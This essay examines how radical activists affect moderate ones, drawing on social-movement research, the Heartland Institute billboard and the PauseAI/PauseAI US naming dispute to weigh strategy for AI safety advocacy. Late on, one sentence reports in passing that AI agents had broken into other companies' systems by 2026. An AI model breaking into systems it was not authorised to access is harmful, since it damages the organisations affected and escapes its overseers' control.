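Separating from the radicals doesn't hurt moderates when the authorities are strong. If the authorities refuse to make concessions, the moderates lose whether or not they separated. Separation may also make a concession more likely, because the authorities can give the moderates something without rewarding the radicals. When the authorities are weak, moderates who stay with the radicals gain whether or not the authorities concede. Those who separate take a risk, because the radicals take over the movement if the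 authorities refuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderates who separate from the radicals have a 50% chance of winning concessions, whether the authorities are strong or weak. If they stay together, the moderates have a 20% chance against strong authorities and a 100% chance against weak ones. Moderates who don't know which kind they face should separate only if they think the chance of facing strong authorities is above 62.5%. At 62.5%, staying together also gives them a 50% chance (0.625 × 20% + 0.375 × 100%).

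AI safety advocates face strong authorities in this sense, since Congress can ignore them with few consequences. The model therefore implies that they would do better to separate from radicals. But it assumes that moderates can separate just by deciding to, and it doesn't include opponents who try to convince the authorities that the two factions are the same.

### When radicals are most likely to do harm

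One proposal is that radicals harm moderates when they use violence. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. During 48 of them, an armed group was also active in the country.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Share that succeeded |
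|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |
| Emerged from within the campaign | 29 | 41% |

Campaigns with an armed group of either kind succeeded 46% of the time. The gap between 46% and 60% could be due to chance, and it was still not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences such as how democratic the country was. Campaigns succeeded less often when the violence came from inside them. This fits the Barcelona riots, which hurt the movement the rioters had ties to, but that difference also disappeared in the fuller analysis.

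Armed groups may indirectly harm nonviolent campaigns by discouraging people from taking part. After adjusting for country size, nonviolent campaigns with an armed group averaged about 50,000 participants, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, and larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. However, Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that campaigns could instead be turning to violence because they are small.

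The lack of a general effect may also be the result of armed groups helping some movements and hurting others. The two researchers studied four campaigns closely and concluded that armed groups hurt the nonviolent movements in Burma in 1988 and South Africa in the 1950s, made no net difference in the Philippines in the 1980s, and may have helped slightly in South Africa between 1983 and 1994. In that last case, the armed wing of the African National Congress mostly attacked facilities and spared white civilians, which probably helped the movement keep its foreign supporters.

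Campaigns to topple a government are very different from lobbying for a safety law. An older study by William Gamson, which Chenoweth and Schock summarise, offers a somewhat closer comparison. It covered 53 American groups between 1800 and 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones pursued the same interests.

Being well organised may also help moderates. Among nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, those with a hierarchy and central leadership were more likely to make substantial gains when a fringe used terrorism. This fits the idea that states make concessions to moderates to sideline the fringe. AI safety has no central leadership, so nobody could negotiate such concessions on its behalf.

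Timing may also matter. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in 2004 that radicals help most at a movement's peak and can do damage once it declines. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell revised this in *Waves of Contention* (2015) after comparing the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements. They found that radicals brought no benefit before or at the peak if the state was repressing the movement heavily. Without such repression, moderates gained by distancing themselves from radicals after the peak or after the movement had won concessions. By autumn 2026, AI safety advocates had won few concessions from Congress and interest in their cause was still rising, so the period when distancing helps most may still be ahead.

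Polarisation should make radicals more likely to harm moderates, because strong opponents can use the radicals to attack the moderates. Momentum for change should make this harm less likely, because a government that expects change anyway has more reason to settle for a moderate version. The radicals' own strength may also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, proposes that weak radical groups make the centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message.

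The amount of discretion officials have can reverse the effect of a radical flank. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. They found that a radical flank led to worse results for the companies when regulators had a lot of discretion, and better results when they had little. If this holds for AI, the same protest could help safety advocates with an agency that has broad powers and hurt them with one that has to follow a narrow statute.

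### The Heartland Institute's billboard

Opponents who try to link a cause to its worst supporters can also damage themselves. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put up a billboard with a photograph of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, and the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" It planned others with Osama bin Laden, Fidel Castro and the murderer Charles Manson. Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, said that the most prominent advocates of global warming were not scientists but people like these.

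Heartland took the billboard down within 24 hours. The insurers State Farm and USAA and the drinks company Diageo withdrew their support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012). So did an association of Bermuda insurers that had given $125,000 over two years. Two speakers pulled out of Heartland's climate conference, and James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman due to speak there, denounced Heartland's "unsavoury tactics", as Maclean's' *Lumping global warming believers in with the Unabomber proves catastrophic* reports. At the end of the conference, Bast admitted that the campaign had cost Heartland heavily, but he also blamed his own financial management, according to Goldenberg's *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* (2012).

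Heartland had tried to associate climate advocates with a radical flank, and in doing so became a radical flank for the sceptics. Its allies left for the same reason that moderates abandon radicals. Donna Laframboise, a writer and one of the speakers, complained that the billboard had harmed her reputation by linking her to an organisation that compared worried people to psychopaths.

Richard Berman's comparison of the Humane Society with PETA lasted much longer than Heartland's billboard, probably because he could point to former PETA employees on the Humane Society's staff. Kaczynski had no role in any climate organisation, and the billboard's slogan insulted the large share of Americans who believed in global warming, including some of Heartland's own sponsors. Plausible comparisons may therefore harm moderates more than wild ones. But the evidence concerns the damage to Heartland, and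 nobody seems to have tested whether the billboard changed opinions of climate advocates. The damage to Heartland also wasn't permanent. Inside Climate News notes that five years later Bast was a guest in the White House Rose Garden when President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

### Condemning radicals

In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained from radical actions only if they distanced themselves from the radicals, which is the clearest reason to condemn them. But participants had just read about the radicals' actions, so the experiment could not test the main risk of condemnation, which is drawing attention to a connection people had never thought of. That risk should be small after a widely reported attack and larger after an offensive post that few people have seen.

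Legislators may respond to distancing too. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (*Are You One of Those Women?*, 2015) studied the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when it campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment. They found that internal conflict helped the movement, because one group could distance itself from another and appeal to the politicians whose votes it needed. This is a single case, but it concerns legislators, the audience the forum commenter worried about.

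Moderates can sometimes stay silent about radicals' extreme rhetoric, but not about their violence. Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, which Chenoweth and Schock summarise, found that moderate organisations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid ones but had to distance themselves from those that used violence.

A group that hastily denies contact with an attacker may have to add to its statement later, as Stop AI did with its first statement about the attack on Altman's home. A group can condemn an attack immediately but check its records before saying that it never had any contact with the attacker.

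### Membership rules and expulsion

A group with rules can offer something more convincing than a statement. PauseAI US could say that it had removed Sam Kirchner long before the threats against OpenAI, and PauseAI forbids members to do anything illegal in its name. One of Scott Alexander's readers wanted moderates to explain what they are doing about the offenders, and this comes close.

But expelling people does not make them less radical. Kirchner went on to co-found Stop AI, and when that group expelled him too, he disappeared. An expelled member no longer has colleagues who might notice a change in mood or argue against a dangerous plan. Robnett and colleagues found that radicals without a formal organisation seemed to provoke more state repression, so expelling radicals may protect one group while making the police more suspicious of everyone else in the movement.

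Many movements cannot use this option. The 15-M movement had no membership list, and no Baptist body had the power to expel Westboro. A group that has rules also becomes responsible for enforcing them, and opponents can present each lapse as proof that the rules are for show.

### Silence and solidarity

The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained slightly. Moderates may gain more from companies. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* models a firm that faces a confrontational activist and a cooperative one, and uses an online experiment to calibrate the model. In the experiment, the more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more participants offered to work with the cooperative one, who did not have to denounce anybody to benefit.

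Charles Dobson's guide *Social Movements* (2001) suggests that moderates have to denounce extremists publicly, but that the most astute will quietly encourage "responsible extremism" at the same time. Doing both is dishonest, and it is risky for a group whose influence depends on officials trusting what it tells them. One leaked message would confirm any accusation that the group secretly supports radicals.

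Open solidarity with radicals at least avoids deceit. But it worked out badly for the lawful wing of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty when the police arrested mostly members of that wing. It worked better in South Africa. According to Chenoweth and Schock, the trade union federation there recognised the symbolic importance of armed resistance but tried to steer militant young people towards nonviolent campaigns. John Braithwaite, who studied the same struggle, concluded that moderates should not create violent factions but should not necessarily shun those that already exist.

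That advice comes from a country where most people could not vote. Advocates who can publish, sue, lobby and stand for election have much less reason to tolerate violence in their own ranks. They still have a reason to keep talking to radicals who have not used violence. Kate Odziemkowska found that moderates with such ties were more willing to accept an invitation from a company under attack.

### Whether AI safety should have a popular movement

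Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks funders and serious organisations should keep away from popular protest altogether. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that such a movement would expose reasonable groups to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He reasoned that because few people know the field well, protests would be its most visible part, and opponents would seize on every mistake. He pointed out that AI safety had already suffered from its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud.

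Leicht knows the research on radical flanks and accepts that activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety groups could meet that condition if the same funders paid for both the protests and the policy work. His doubt has some basis, since the Future of Life Institute funds both PauseAI and the publisher of Transformer, a news site that covers PauseAI.

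His second argument is that paying for a movement could make politicians discount even the support that would have existed without it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine, and that its opponents could have dismissed it if safety funders had organised it.

Leicht also expects a movement to drift away from reducing AI risk. The policies that would reduce the risk change as the technology does, and a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have had an unworkable demand once models passed that level. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht predicts that simpler causes, such as anger at big companies, would take over.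 He prefers narrow groups that represent a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Events in 2026 supported some of these points more than others. The critics who attacked AI safety groups in September focused on donors and hidden interests, much as Leicht had predicted, and said little about protesters. But Greg Casar and Lori Trahan promoted their bills at the Future of Life Institute's conference that month, even though the institute had funded PauseAI. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems by then, which may have made lawmakers willing to overlook associations that would have put them off a year earlier.

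Organisers think private advice has no influence unless voters support it. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* says PauseAI's mission is to build a global constituency that can create the political will for an international pause. It calls this achievable and probably decisive, which is ambitious for a movement whose protests have usually been small. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that almost no major AI safety organisation had tried activism or coalition-building, and that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. Organisers also cite PauseAI's argument that peaceful groups give frightened people an alternative to acting alone.

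Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer an example of unpopular protest that seemed to help. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had failed, but Social Change Lab credits them with greatly raising the issue's profile. More moderate groups then gained ground and policy changed. This suggests that a radical flank could help AI safety in the same way when few people have heard of it, but the benefit should shrink once the subject is widely discussed, as it was by autumn 2026.

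Organisers disagree about how broad a coalition to build. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants to welcome anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reasons, but also to avoid the party divisions that overtook climate policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm such an alliance, citing arguments about data centres' water use. A larger coalition also contains more people whose behaviour its leaders can't control.

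### Whether moderates should soften their views

A moderate can also try to avoid stigma by sounding less alarmed. The reply in the original forum exchange warned that this could mislead listeners. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour makes a similar complaint about policy organisations and think tanks. Alfour, who devised a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI to tell politicians directly about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, says that most policymakers have never heard the argument. He says the organisations worry about respectability because they wrongly assume politicians have heard it and need persuading.

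If Alfour is right, an adviser who believes extinction is likely but talks only about transparency rules leaves a lawmaker worse informed than a frank adviser would. A lawmaker who later learns what the adviser really thinks may also feel deceived, which would harm the adviser's reputation more than the opinion itself would. Alfour is defending his own campaign, but in September members of Congress showed interest in Nate Soares's bluntest warnings, which gives Alfour's view some support.

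Being frank should also be fairly safe for other moderates, because in Simpson and colleagues' experiments a radical agenda hurt only the group that held it. Frankness does not require anyone to sound more worried than they are, and many moderates in AI safety sincerely think the risk is lower or that a ban would not work.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

A distinct name is one of the easiest ways for a group to protect its own reputation. Friends of the Earth had one when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, but PauseAI and PauseAI US have nearly the same name. PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, but someone who hears both names will naturally assume that PauseAI US is a branch of PauseAI.

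PauseAI's structure makes that mistake easier to make. PauseAI explains that its national groups typically have their own legal entity, website and strategy, so having these doesn't show that PauseAI US is outside PauseAI. Even Goldman, who took care to distinguish the groups, described a global movement with local chapters that "includes a separate organization called Pause AI US".

One reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that anything good PauseAI or PauseAI US does will reflect well on the other, and that only a name change, not a disclaimer, would prevent this. The same logic applies to anything bad. The reader added that the problem might not need solving, which is reasonable as long as both groups behave well. PauseAI's side has acknowledged that the similar names confuse people, and left PauseAI US out of an account of its work partly to avoid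 adding to the confusion.

Both groups are lawful, and their dispute seems to be partly about how harshly to speak of people who build AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities and has grown increasingly critical of them, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that a funder could offer Elmore a deal in which she would give the name to the international organisation, start a new group with a more polemical name and mission, and be slightly more cautious about criticising people.

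Such a deal would let each group keep its style and take responsibility for its own statements, but Elmore would lose a name that supporters, journalists and congressional offices already know. PauseAI could change its name instead, but it would lose the recognition it has built since 2023 and have to explain for some time that it used to be called PauseAI.
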